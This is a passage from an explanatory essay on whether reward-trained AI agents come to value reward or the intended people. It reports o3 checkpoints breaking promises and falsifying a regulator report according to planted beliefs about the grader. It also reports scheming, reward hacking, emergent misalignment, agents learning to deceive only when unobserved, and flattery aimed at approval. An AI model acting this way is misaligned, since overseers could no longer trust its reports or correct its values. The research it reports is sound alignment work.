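For the late checkpoint, 87 per cent was close to the rate before it had read any of the documents. Believing that the grader rewards finishing by any means hardly changed its behaviour, which suggests that it had already been acting as if this were true. The opposite belief almost stopped it from breaking promises, even though OpenAI's leadership now supposedly wanted the task finished. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because both repeatedly mentioned honesty, and what the grader supposedly rewarded made much less difference.

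The same thing happened in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report to a regulator. An examiner who tested only the copy that broke 9 per cent of its promises would have thought it fairly honest, but its honesty depended on a belief about grading that it had learned from a few thousand documents.

### Could the late checkpoint just remember more?

The late checkpoint might follow the grader more because it recalls the documents better. Every checkpoint could report what the grader preferred when asked directly, but the late one brought up the planted facts more often while working on tasks. On ten of the task sets, it did so in about 11 per cent of the answers with the longest reasoning, compared with about 1 per cent for the early checkpoint.

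Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model had correctly recalled a planted preference. The grader's lead over each of the other parties still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7 per cent. But the filter removed nearly all of the early checkpoint's answers on those ten sets of tasks, which weakens this result. A better argument against recall as the explanation is that the late checkpoint should also have remembered more about users and the leadership, yet the gap between those two hardly changed. Thinking of the grader more often while writing code may itself be part of reward-seeking, in which case the filter removes some of what the researchers wanted to measure.

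They also considered whether the late checkpoint had come to find the documents about users and leadership less believable than those about the grader. When they asked it to rate how realistic the documents were, it gave slightly lower ratings than the early checkpoint did for all four parties alike. They did not test whether "grader" is simply a concept closer to programming than "user". Setting the grader against an official style guide for programmers would help settle this.

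The results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The team needed many attempts to find a recipe for planting beliefs that worked, so finding no gap in a new model could mean either that the model is not a reward-seeker or that the planting failed. More capable models may also learn to recognise planted beliefs. Still, rival explanations based on memory or wording do not easily explain a change that centres on the grader and also appears in cheating models from another laboratory.

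### Must an agent trained on reward want reward?

Researchers argued about this long before anyone could measure it. Turner's 2022 essay, which gave the choice between pizza and reward, opposed the common assumption that training an agent on reward makes it want reward. Turner argued that a reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, and these are usually about the task, as in shard theory's example of the child who comes to want juice. On this view, a robot rewarded by the press of a button for binning rubbish would come to want the rubbish binned. It would have no reason to press the button itself, since that would leave the rubbish on the floor.

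Turner also answered the argument that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. Evolution, for example, selected animals for leaving descendants and produced animals that want food, sex and company.

In a later reply, Turner says that language models that cheat on tests do not prove the essay wrong, because "reward hacking" covers two different things. One is finding an unintended way to complete a task, as a model does when it writes the expected answers into its program. The other, which the essay was about, is tampering with the reward signal because the agent wants it for its own sake. When Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

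But Turner has withdrawn the essay's argument that other values form first because an agent knows nothing of reward early in training. Language models know about reward from the start, so training can strengthen thoughts about it immediately. Turner now thinks agents that want reward are more likely than they seemed in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce an agent that reliably prefers a higher reward signal to a finished task and tampers with the signal to get it.

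The o3 results don't contradict that prediction. The late checkpoint broke its promise in order to finish a task that it expected the grader to approve of, and nobody offered it a way to get the number without doing the task. In the terms of the first table, it behaved like a model that pursues the grader's approval. The results do count against a broader reading of the essay, in which trained models care about their tasks and ignore how anyone scores their work.

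Critics argue that even the simplest kind of reward training can produce an agent that aims at reward. One describes a network that chooses between two levers, where only the left lever gives a reward. The network learns to choose left, and if the experimenter stops training and then moves the reward to the right lever, it keeps choosing left forever. A second network receives its recent rewards as input and trains on many rounds in which the reward keeps switching between levers. It learns to change levers after a few failures, and it still does so after training ends and its weights are fixed. Both networks are trained by the same method, but the second has learned to follow the reward when it moves.

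This shows that the method alone doesn't determine whether a network learns to track reward. The second network did so because its training included many cases that separated the reward from any particular lever. Training a language model on programming tasks with many different graders may have a similar effect. Critics add that an agent that picks whichever plan it predicts will bring the most reward aims at reward by design. Turner's essay was mainly about agents that don't work this way. Language models are hard to classify because nobody builds such a planner into them, but they may well learn to plan.

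### Several motives that training can't tell apart

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats these positions as rival guesses about which motives survive the same training process. A motive gains influence over a model's behaviour to the extent that acting on it causes training to strengthen it. If reward alone determines what training strengthens, three kinds of motive do equally well.

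A model may want reward, or something very close to it. It may instead want something it can get only after its release, such as long-term power, and earn reward in order to be released, which researchers call *scheming*. Or it may have several narrower motives, such as passing tests, pleasing the user and keeping code tidy, which together happen to earn full reward. Turner's picture of an agent with many small values roughly fits this third possibility.

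The motive that developers intend is often at a disadvantage. If a test is wrong, a model that wants to follow the user's instructions loses reward that a model with any of the other three motives would collect. Developers can correct the test, or they can change the instructions during training to permit whatever the grader rewards, so that a model that follows them loses no reward.

When several motives fit the training equally well, which one a model ends up with depends on which ones it starts with and which are easiest to learn. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to updating a prior belief on evidence. Suppose the intended motive starts with 100 times as much influence as reward-seeking, and each stage of training multiplies the relative influence of reward-seeking by 1.5. After five stages the intended motive is still 13 times as strong, but reward-seeking overtakes it in the twelfth.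 A small flaw in the grading might therefore do little harm in a short training run but a lot in a long one.

Developers also filter models after training by testing them before release. A test that offers reward for bad behaviour may expose a model that simply pursues reward. Testing works less well against a scheming model, which has a reason to pass. The account also leaves out the possibility that a model caught cheating early on may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded, and that a model that reflects on its own goals may revise them in ways that reward doesn't explain.

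### When does thinking about reward pay?

*Physics of RL* (2026) presents a simplified mathematical model of when reward-seeking should spread during training. On each attempt at a task, the simulated agent either thinks about what the grader will reward or relies on know-how specific to that task. The approach that earns more reward becomes more common, and the agent gets better at each approach with use.

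Whether reward-seeking becomes common therefore depends on how fast it spreads compared with how fast the ordinary approach improves. Suppose an agent thinks about the grader in one attempt in a thousand, and succeeds in 60 per cent of those attempts but only 40 per cent of the rest. Reward-seeking starts to spread, but the agent also practises the ordinary approach in the other 999 attempts. If the ordinary approach reaches 60 per cent while thoughts of the grader are still rare, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stops spreading.

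More varied training can favor a habit of asking what the grader wants. That habit can help with both sorting names and solving a physics problem, while know-how about sorting names is of little use in physics. If the habit carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary know-how does, and gives some advantage on average, then adding kinds of task eventually makes it prevail. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more kinds of task this takes. In the simulations, plotting the starting rate against the number of kinds of task needed gives nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplies the number needed by about the same factor.

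This is the opposite of what happened in the coin game, where more varied levels taught the agent the intended goal. Both results can be true because variety removes proxies that work only in some places, such as the right-hand wall, but the grader is present in every task.

This is still a hypothesis. The simulation assumes that an agent's improvement at a task doesn't carry over to when it is thinking about the grader. That is surely wrong, since a model that can't write the required program gains little from working out what the grader rewards. Readers also objected that reasoning about the grader takes effort, which the simulation ignores, and that honest skills such as arithmetic also carry over between tasks. The proposed next step is to measure these quantities in small language models. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), from the research group Geodesic,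 uses another simplified model to argue that the strategies a model tries first can determine what it ends up learning. If that is right, what a model has read about AI and reward before training begins could matter a good deal.

### Approval as a means or an end

Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a reward-seeker wants approval for its own sake. When a grader is watching, a model that does behaves the same way as one that needs approval in order to be released. The late o3 checkpoint resembles Wolfe's chimpanzees, which worked hard for poker chips that they could always exchange for grapes. With the chimpanzees, an experimenter could make the chips worthless and see whether the animals still worked for them.

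Mallen and Shlegeris discuss a comparable test for models, in which developers make a believable offer of high reward for a harmful act and tell the model that they will retrain it if it accepts. A model that wants reward for its own sake should accept, while one that wants influence after its release should refuse.

The test works only if the model believes the offer, and the o3 checkpoints rarely took a situation at face value. They wrote at length about what a task was really testing, including what the developers wanted them to think the developers wanted. Researchers who studied this reasoning could not tell whether the model sought reward as an end or as a means. They doubted that it was steadily pursuing a hidden long-term goal, but they based this on its abilities, not on evidence about what it wanted.

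Removing the grader is no easier. Like the agent in the coin game, a released model whose weights no longer change doesn't learn from the absence of reward. If it treats any conversation as possibly part of its training, it may keep aiming for high grades after grading has stopped.

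## How could training attach value to the intended people?

The designers of Ana's robot want it to value Ana, but nothing in its training so far separates her from the badge, the bell or the reward signal. They could change what surrounds her when a reward arrives, change what triggers the reward, or change the robot's values directly. Researchers have proposed versions of all three.

### Separating Ana from her badge

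The most obvious change is to stop Ana and the badge from always appearing together. On some evenings she can charge the robot without wearing the badge, and on others a neighbour can wear it with no charge following. The designers can vary the bell, the room and the hour in the same way. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, value will then shift to Ana from anything that predicts the charge less reliably than she does. In the coin game, agents improved greatly when the coin was placed randomly in a small share of levels, and minimax regret training can work with even fewer such cases.

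But designers can vary only what they have thought of. Nobody planned for an agent that found yellow lines using only the green part of the picture. Some things, such as Ana's voice, also can't be separated from her in ordinary life, so a robot that values only the voice will seem to value Ana herself until someone plays it a recording.

The reward is even harder to separate from her, because every training case the designers add includes it. Using many graders with different tastes might keep the robot from becoming attached to any one of them, but it could also strengthen the general habit of asking what the grader wants.

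### Letting Ana come first

The robot could also get to know Ana before it sees the badge. Blocking, in which an established cue keeps a later one from gaining value, would then favour her. In the earlier example, Ana had a salience of 0.1 and the badge 0.3. If she charges the robot for ten evenings without the badge, her value reaches 0.65. If she then wears the badge every evening, they split the remaining 0.35, and she ends with 0.74 and the badge with 0.26. If she instead spends twenty evenings without the badge first, she ends with 0.91, compared with 0.25 if she wears it from the start.

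Designers can't rely on blocking, which failed in fifteen experiments with rats and mice. In the maze agents that learned one goal after another, the earlier goal reduced the value the later one gained but didn't eliminate it. The head start also lasts only while the badge adds no information. If Ana is at home all day and puts on the badge just before she charges the robot, the badge predicts the charge better than she does, and the value will gradually shift from her to the badge.

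Young animals often have this kind of head start, because their sensitive period usually comes while their mother is nearby. But language models have read about graders and scores before they receive their first reward, so the unwanted cue gets the head start unless developers remove such text.

### Rewarding a smile or rewarding her condition

So far, the robot's reward has been electric current, which doesn't depend on how Ana is doing. The designers could instead reward the robot whenever she smiles. Turner once asked what would happen if a trainer watched an agent through a webcam and pressed a reward button whenever its behaviour made the trainer smile. Turner suggested that the agent might acquire many small tendencies, such as telling a joke when someone is nearby. Two common answers are that a sufficiently capable agent would seize the button or that it would paralyse the trainer's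 face into a smile, but Turner thought both assumed too much about what the agent would learn to value.

A joke-telling robot is much less alarming than one that paralyses faces, but it could still fail Ana. She may smile politely when she is in pain, or cry while she is glad of the company. These are distinguishing cases because a reward based on her condition would treat them differently from a reward for smiles. The designers might base that reward on how well she sleeps, what her doctor finds, and what she says in a careful interview at the end of each month.

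These measures are all still signals of well-being. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes points out that if signs of happiness and distress determine the reward, an AI can score higher by forcing people to appear happier or by altering the people themselves. He challenges readers to write down any reward function for human well-being and offers to explain how an AI could exploit it. A better measure would still help with a household robot of modest ability, since a month of good sleep is harder to fake than a smile. It offers less protection against an agent capable enough to manipulate the doctor and the interview too.

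### How small a bonus is too large?

Ana's recovery from an illness might take months, so designers may want to give the robot small bonuses along the way. Marklund and colleagues showed that an agent can get stuck collecting such bonuses. In their example with the common, instrumental and terminal states, the true reward in the instrumental state is −1 per step, but suppose the designers mistakenly give a bonus, *b*, instead.

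Their conditions for this failure give a simple threshold. Let *M* be the prize and *n* the average number of steps the agent waits in the common state. A full round takes *n* + 2 steps and earns *M* + *b* by the designers' scoring, whereas staying in the instrumental state earns *b* on every step. Staying therefore scores better whenever

*b* > *M* / (*n* + 1)

With a prize of 20 and a bonus of 1, an average wait of 15 steps puts the threshold at 1.25, so the agent keeps going for the prize. If the wait is 100 steps, the threshold falls to about 0.2. The agent then stays where it is, because staying scores 1 per step and the full round scores only 0.21. But staying actually loses 1 per step, while the full round would have gained 0.19.

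A smaller bonus can displace the prize when the agent has to wait longer for another chance at it. If the prize can come only once, any positive bonus is enough in the long run. Marklund and colleagues describe an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the agent had to climb a ladder and get a key to complete the level. Finishing the level ended the game, and the learned reward function rewarded the agent for being at the top of the ladder, so it stayed there indefinitely.

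They also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. The therapist first asks the patient to resist the urge for perhaps a minute, then for longer. If it earns credit each time the patient resists briefly, it might never move on to longer periods, since a cured patient leaves and brings no more credit. A robot caring for Ana could have the same incentive to keep her slightly ill.

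Engineers can partly fix this with a method that Andrew Ng and colleagues set out in 1999. It rewards the agent for making progress instead of for the stage it has reached, and deducts the same amount when the agent goes backwards. The agent then earns nothing by waiting on the ladder, and nothing overall by climbing up and down it. Keramati and Gutkin's formula for bodily drives rewards change in the same way. This method stops the bonuses from changing which behaviour is best, but it can't correct a mistake about what the prize should be.

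### Explaining away the unwanted behaviour

Sometimes designers know that their training examples contain something they don't want the agent to learn. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) deal with this by adding to these examples an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then removing the instruction when they use the model.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, on answers to maths questions, half in Spanish and half in French. The trained model answered new questions in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish training examples only, the trained model reliably answered in French. In another experiment, every training answer was both in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the same instruction during training, the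 model learned to answer in English, often in capitals.

Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. This resembles blocking, with the instruction as the established cue. The content of the instruction matters, since a similar-looking one that didn't mention the unwanted behaviour had no such effect. An instruction that relied on an invented fact worked only after they had taught the model that fact.

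They also tested the method on *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving dangerous medical advice. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the general misbehaviour, though the model still learned to write insecure code.

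The main objection is that the behaviour may return when the situation resembles training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the inoculating instruction could still trigger misbehaviour, as could innocent instructions of a similar form, even those with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the training examples came from the model itself or included reasoning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that an instruction revives the behaviour more strongly when the internal activity it produces is closer to that produced by the training instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used instructions built around an invented word. Later instructions containing the word made the model behave worse, often even when they negated it.

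Diluting bad examples with good ones has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions, but to 22.3 per cent when they asked it to format its answers as Python code. Someone who tested it only with ordinary questions would have thought the training harmless. There may be ways to weaken these triggers. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that misbehaviour spread less to related instructions when researchers mixed self-reports into the inoculated training.

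Inoculation would probably do little to separate Ana from her badge. Spanish and capital letters are different features of an answer, so an instruction can account for the Spanish and leave the model to learn only the capitals. But the robot makes the same movements whether it is following Ana or her badge, so an instruction to follow the badge would account for all of them and might leave it with nothing to learn about Ana. The method suits unwanted behaviour that designers can describe and that looks different from what they want, such as cheating on a test.

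### Learning not to get caught

A robot that depends on Ana for its charge may also discover that it can take electricity without permission. If she punishes it when she finds out, the designers hope it will come to dislike breaking the rule, but Byrnes argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that it will learn to dislike getting caught. He calls a reward *behaviourist* if it depends only on what the agent does and what happens in the world, not on what the agent is thinking. Under such a reward, the robot isn't punished for thefts that nobody detects.

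Suppose the robot gains 1 unit of reward from an undetected theft and loses 5 when Ana catches it. If she catches nine thefts in ten when she is present, the robot loses an average of 4.4 per theft, so it has good reason to stop. But if she catches only one in a hundred when she is out, it gains an average of 0.94 per theft. A learner that can tell these situations apart will steal only when she is out.

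Byrnes considers several solutions to this problem. The designers could set traps, giving the robot opportunities to steal that look safe and punishing it when it takes them. He compares this to punishing a prisoner for failed escapes. The prisoner learns which escapes fail, but will still leave if a riot kills the guards and opens the gate. The designers might also hope that "don't steal" is simpler to learn than "don't steal unless nobody will notice". Byrnes replies that game-playing programs can already learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man unless they are blue.

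The prison comparison assumes part of what Byrnes needs to show. The prisoner wanted to leave before anyone punished him, whereas a robot has no wish to steal until something gives it one. Byrnes answers that no supervisor catches everything, so the robot will sometimes break a rule, benefit, and learn from that. How much it learns depends on how often this happens and how widely the robot generalises. Byrnes acknowledges that learning algorithms don't generally find the best possible strategy, so his argument doesn't prove that every such agent will scheme.

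He is mainly concerned with a future AI that learns much as a brain does, and he thinks the usual training of chatbots on human ratings is too weak to produce this result. But a language model can already acquire a milder version of the problem. The late o3 checkpoint's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

### Rewarding what the robot believes

Byrnes proposes that the reward should depend partly on the agent's thoughts. To explain why, he imagines that an all-powerful being offers him a button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens he will never meet and give his spouse a small bubble tea. He wouldn't press it, even though nobody would ever find out. On his theory of human social instincts, the thought that the aliens would suffer itself produces a negative reward.

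A robot with a similar reward would have a reason to treat Ana well when she was away. If it understood that drawing too much power would spoil the food in her freezer, the thought of her distress would count against doing so, even if she would blame the electricity company rather than the robot.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) outlines how engineers might train an AI to value the intended people. The AI could watch many videos of people and form its own concepts of their emotions, which the engineers would then find inside its network and label. They would need to make sure, perhaps with face and voice detectors, that the AI was using those concepts to think about a real person. The AI would also talk with people who could react to what it did.

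Nobody has built such a system, and a reward based on thoughts isn't automatically safe. Curiosity rewards also depend on what an agent knows, and Byrnes thinks they make the problem worse. A robot rewarded for believing that Ana is happy could benefit from deceiving itself, and it might learn to exploit any errors in the labels inside its network.

People are also an imperfect model for how to train an AI to value the intended people. A reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* objected that for most of history, people lived alongside slaves without being troubled by their suffering. The reader thinks much of modern compassion comes from culture and reasoning, which an AI might learn from text without copying human instincts.

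### When should learning stop?

Designers also have to decide how long rewards should keep changing the robot's values. In the example where Ana and someone else took turns wearing the badge, stopping the learning after four pairs of evenings would have left the robot valuing the badge slightly more than Ana, though further learning would soon have reversed this. But if the designers never stop the learning, and a loose wire one day makes the meter read "charging", the robot will learn to value the wire.

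Byrnes describes a dilemma in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. The longer an agent updates its desires, the more closely they fit the reward function, including its errors, and Byrnes argues that too much updating leads the agent to exploit a faulty reward. If the updating stops too early, the agent keeps whatever mistakes it has made so far, which on this view results in goal misgeneralisation.

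Byrnes doubts that agents usually learn the intended goal before they learn the errors. He expects an agent to learn to avoid being caught misleading people before it learns to avoid misleading them, because a person's annoyance at discovering a lie is easy to observe. In that case, designers could not stop training at a point where the agent had learned the intended goal but not the error.

An agent may also influence what it comes to value, instead of leaving this to its designers. Just as people avoid addictive drugs so that they don't start wanting them, an AI that understood its own training could avoid experiences that would change its values. This would help if its values were already good, but it would also prevent designers from correcting bad ones.

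The sensitive period of young animals is one compromise, but it protects mistaken attachments as well as good ones. Byrnes suggests a more selective one, in which an agent updates some values only in suitable circumstances. For instance, it might revise its sense of how people feel only when a person is present. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he corrects an impression he had formed while working on the earlier essay. He now thinks that pausing the updates doesn't make an agent kind, and that on its own it produces things like phobias. In his view, kindness comes from rewarding the right belief, such as the belief that someone else is happy.

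He finds both sides of the dilemma hard to accept and admits he has not settled on an answer. If forced to choose, he would mostly let the updating continue, since human values also keep changing. He hopes that a capable AI would use foresight to protect the values that mattered to it. That depends on the AI having good values by the time it is able to protect them.

### Setting a value by hand

If rewards instil values so imprecisely, engineers might skip them. In 2023 Byrnes proposed finding the concept of "human flourishing" inside an AI and directly assigning that concept a very high value. The engineers would then stop the AI from learning any other desire of comparable strength. For the household robot, they would look for the part of its network that represents Ana and edit the value attached to it.

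This idea gets a little support from the maze experiment in which researchers steered an agent by editing its internal signals. But those signals tracked the position of a piece of cheese, which is far simpler than a person's welfare. Engineers might also edit the wrong concept. The activity that appears whenever Ana is on camera could represent Ana, her face, or pictures of her. Even a high value for the right concept wouldn't specify what the robot should do for Ana, so it might collect photographs of her.

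Byrnes's own doubts have grown since 2023, mainly because concepts change as an agent learns. "Flourishing" is a loose set of associations that usually occur together. In an unfamiliar situation, some may occur without the others, and the AI would have to decide which mattered. His example is whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which could make the person happier but could also conflict with respect for their beliefs.

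Byrnes thinks people underestimate this difficulty because of how they use the word "flourishing". When people ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they are largely asking whether it seems good to them, and they consult their own social instincts to decide. An AI that had learned only the word's associations would lack those instincts. Some readers reply that today's language models already judge unusual cases sensibly. Byrnes answers that these cases are less unusual than they look, since the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. The two sides disagree partly about how different the future will be from anything in that text.

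### Four tests for the robot

Whichever method the designers choose, they will need to check what the robot has come to value. The experiments on animals suggest four changes they could make.

| Change | If the robot does this | It suggests that |
|---|---|---|
| Ana moves out and a timer starts the charger | It soon stops looking for her | She was a means to the charge |
| | It keeps looking for her long after learning that the timer works | She has value apart from the charge |
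| The neighbour wears the badge and Ana doesn't | It follows the neighbour | The badge has more value than Ana |
| | It follows Ana | It values something else about her, such as her face or voice |
| The robot's battery is full | It ignores Ana | It wants her only when it needs a charge |
| | It still seeks her out | Her value has outlasted the need, or it is acting from habit |
| Following the badge cancels the charge | It soon stops following | The badge was a means to the charge |
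| | It keeps following | The badge has a pull of its own, as the light did for the pigeons |

No row is enough by itself. A robot that still seeks out Ana when its battery is full might be following a routine, so the designers should also test whether it will learn a new action to reach her. They should leave its learning on during the tests and repeat the tests on robots from several training runs. Even then, a robot that recognises a test may do what it thinks the testers want.

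### Her company, her approval and her good

A robot could pass all these tests and still be bad for Ana. If it values being with her, it might hide her keys to keep her at home. A better test would give the robot a chance to do something that helps Ana but takes her away from it, such as reminding her to catch a train. She shouldn't be able to find out that the robot helped, in case it wants her gratitude.

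Gratitude and praise are easy to use as rewards, so an agent trained on them is likely to value a person's approval instead of her good. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers an AI that wants the approval of a man named Hugh. Hugh may approve of its honesty one time and its hard work another, but he expresses approval every time. The AI is therefore likely to learn to make a good impression on Hugh, even if that requires lying to him. Byrnes argues that an AI that wants approval right away will flatter people, and that one that wants their eventual approval has a reason to brainwash them.

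Byrnes sees more promise in starting from something the agent already enjoys. In his example, Bob loves wine, comes to admire people who share his enthusiasm, imagines how they would see him, and begins to take pride in being a connoisseur. Similarly, an AI that disliked being confused might come to take pride in understanding things and explaining them honestly. It would then tell Ana that her favourite medicine wasn't working, even if she didn't want to hear it. The evidence for this is thin. It comes largely from Byrnes's reflections on his own scrupulous honesty, and he is unsure how the mechanism works. He calls building an AI of this kind his favourite plan, but he expects it to fail and likes the alternatives even less.

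### Who else counts?

Even if the designers succeed completely and the robot wants what is good for Ana, it may be indifferent to her neighbour. It might, for example, unplug the neighbour's medical equipment to keep Ana's heating on. Attachment, as Bowlby used the word, is to a particular individual, and a strong tie to one person does not require concern for others.

A reward that responded to people in general would widen the agent's concern, but the designers would have to decide whom to include. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two possible errors, an AI that cares as little about people as most people care about bacteria and one that spends resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Human concern has no fixed boundary. Someone who has never thought about bees may start to care about them after reading an essay or because their friends do. Byrnes leans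 towards building an AI that responds specifically to people and treats animals well because people want it to, which would leave animals dependent on human opinion.

Byrnes thinks that a powerful AI that cared only about everyone's happiness might strap people to tables and give them heroin. Most people would hate this prospect, so he wants to combine sympathy with a desire for approval, which in humans supports respect for other people's wishes. But a desire for approval also tempts an AI to flatter and deceive. He argues that there should be some strength of sympathy that matters without overwhelming everything else, but he doesn't know what it is.
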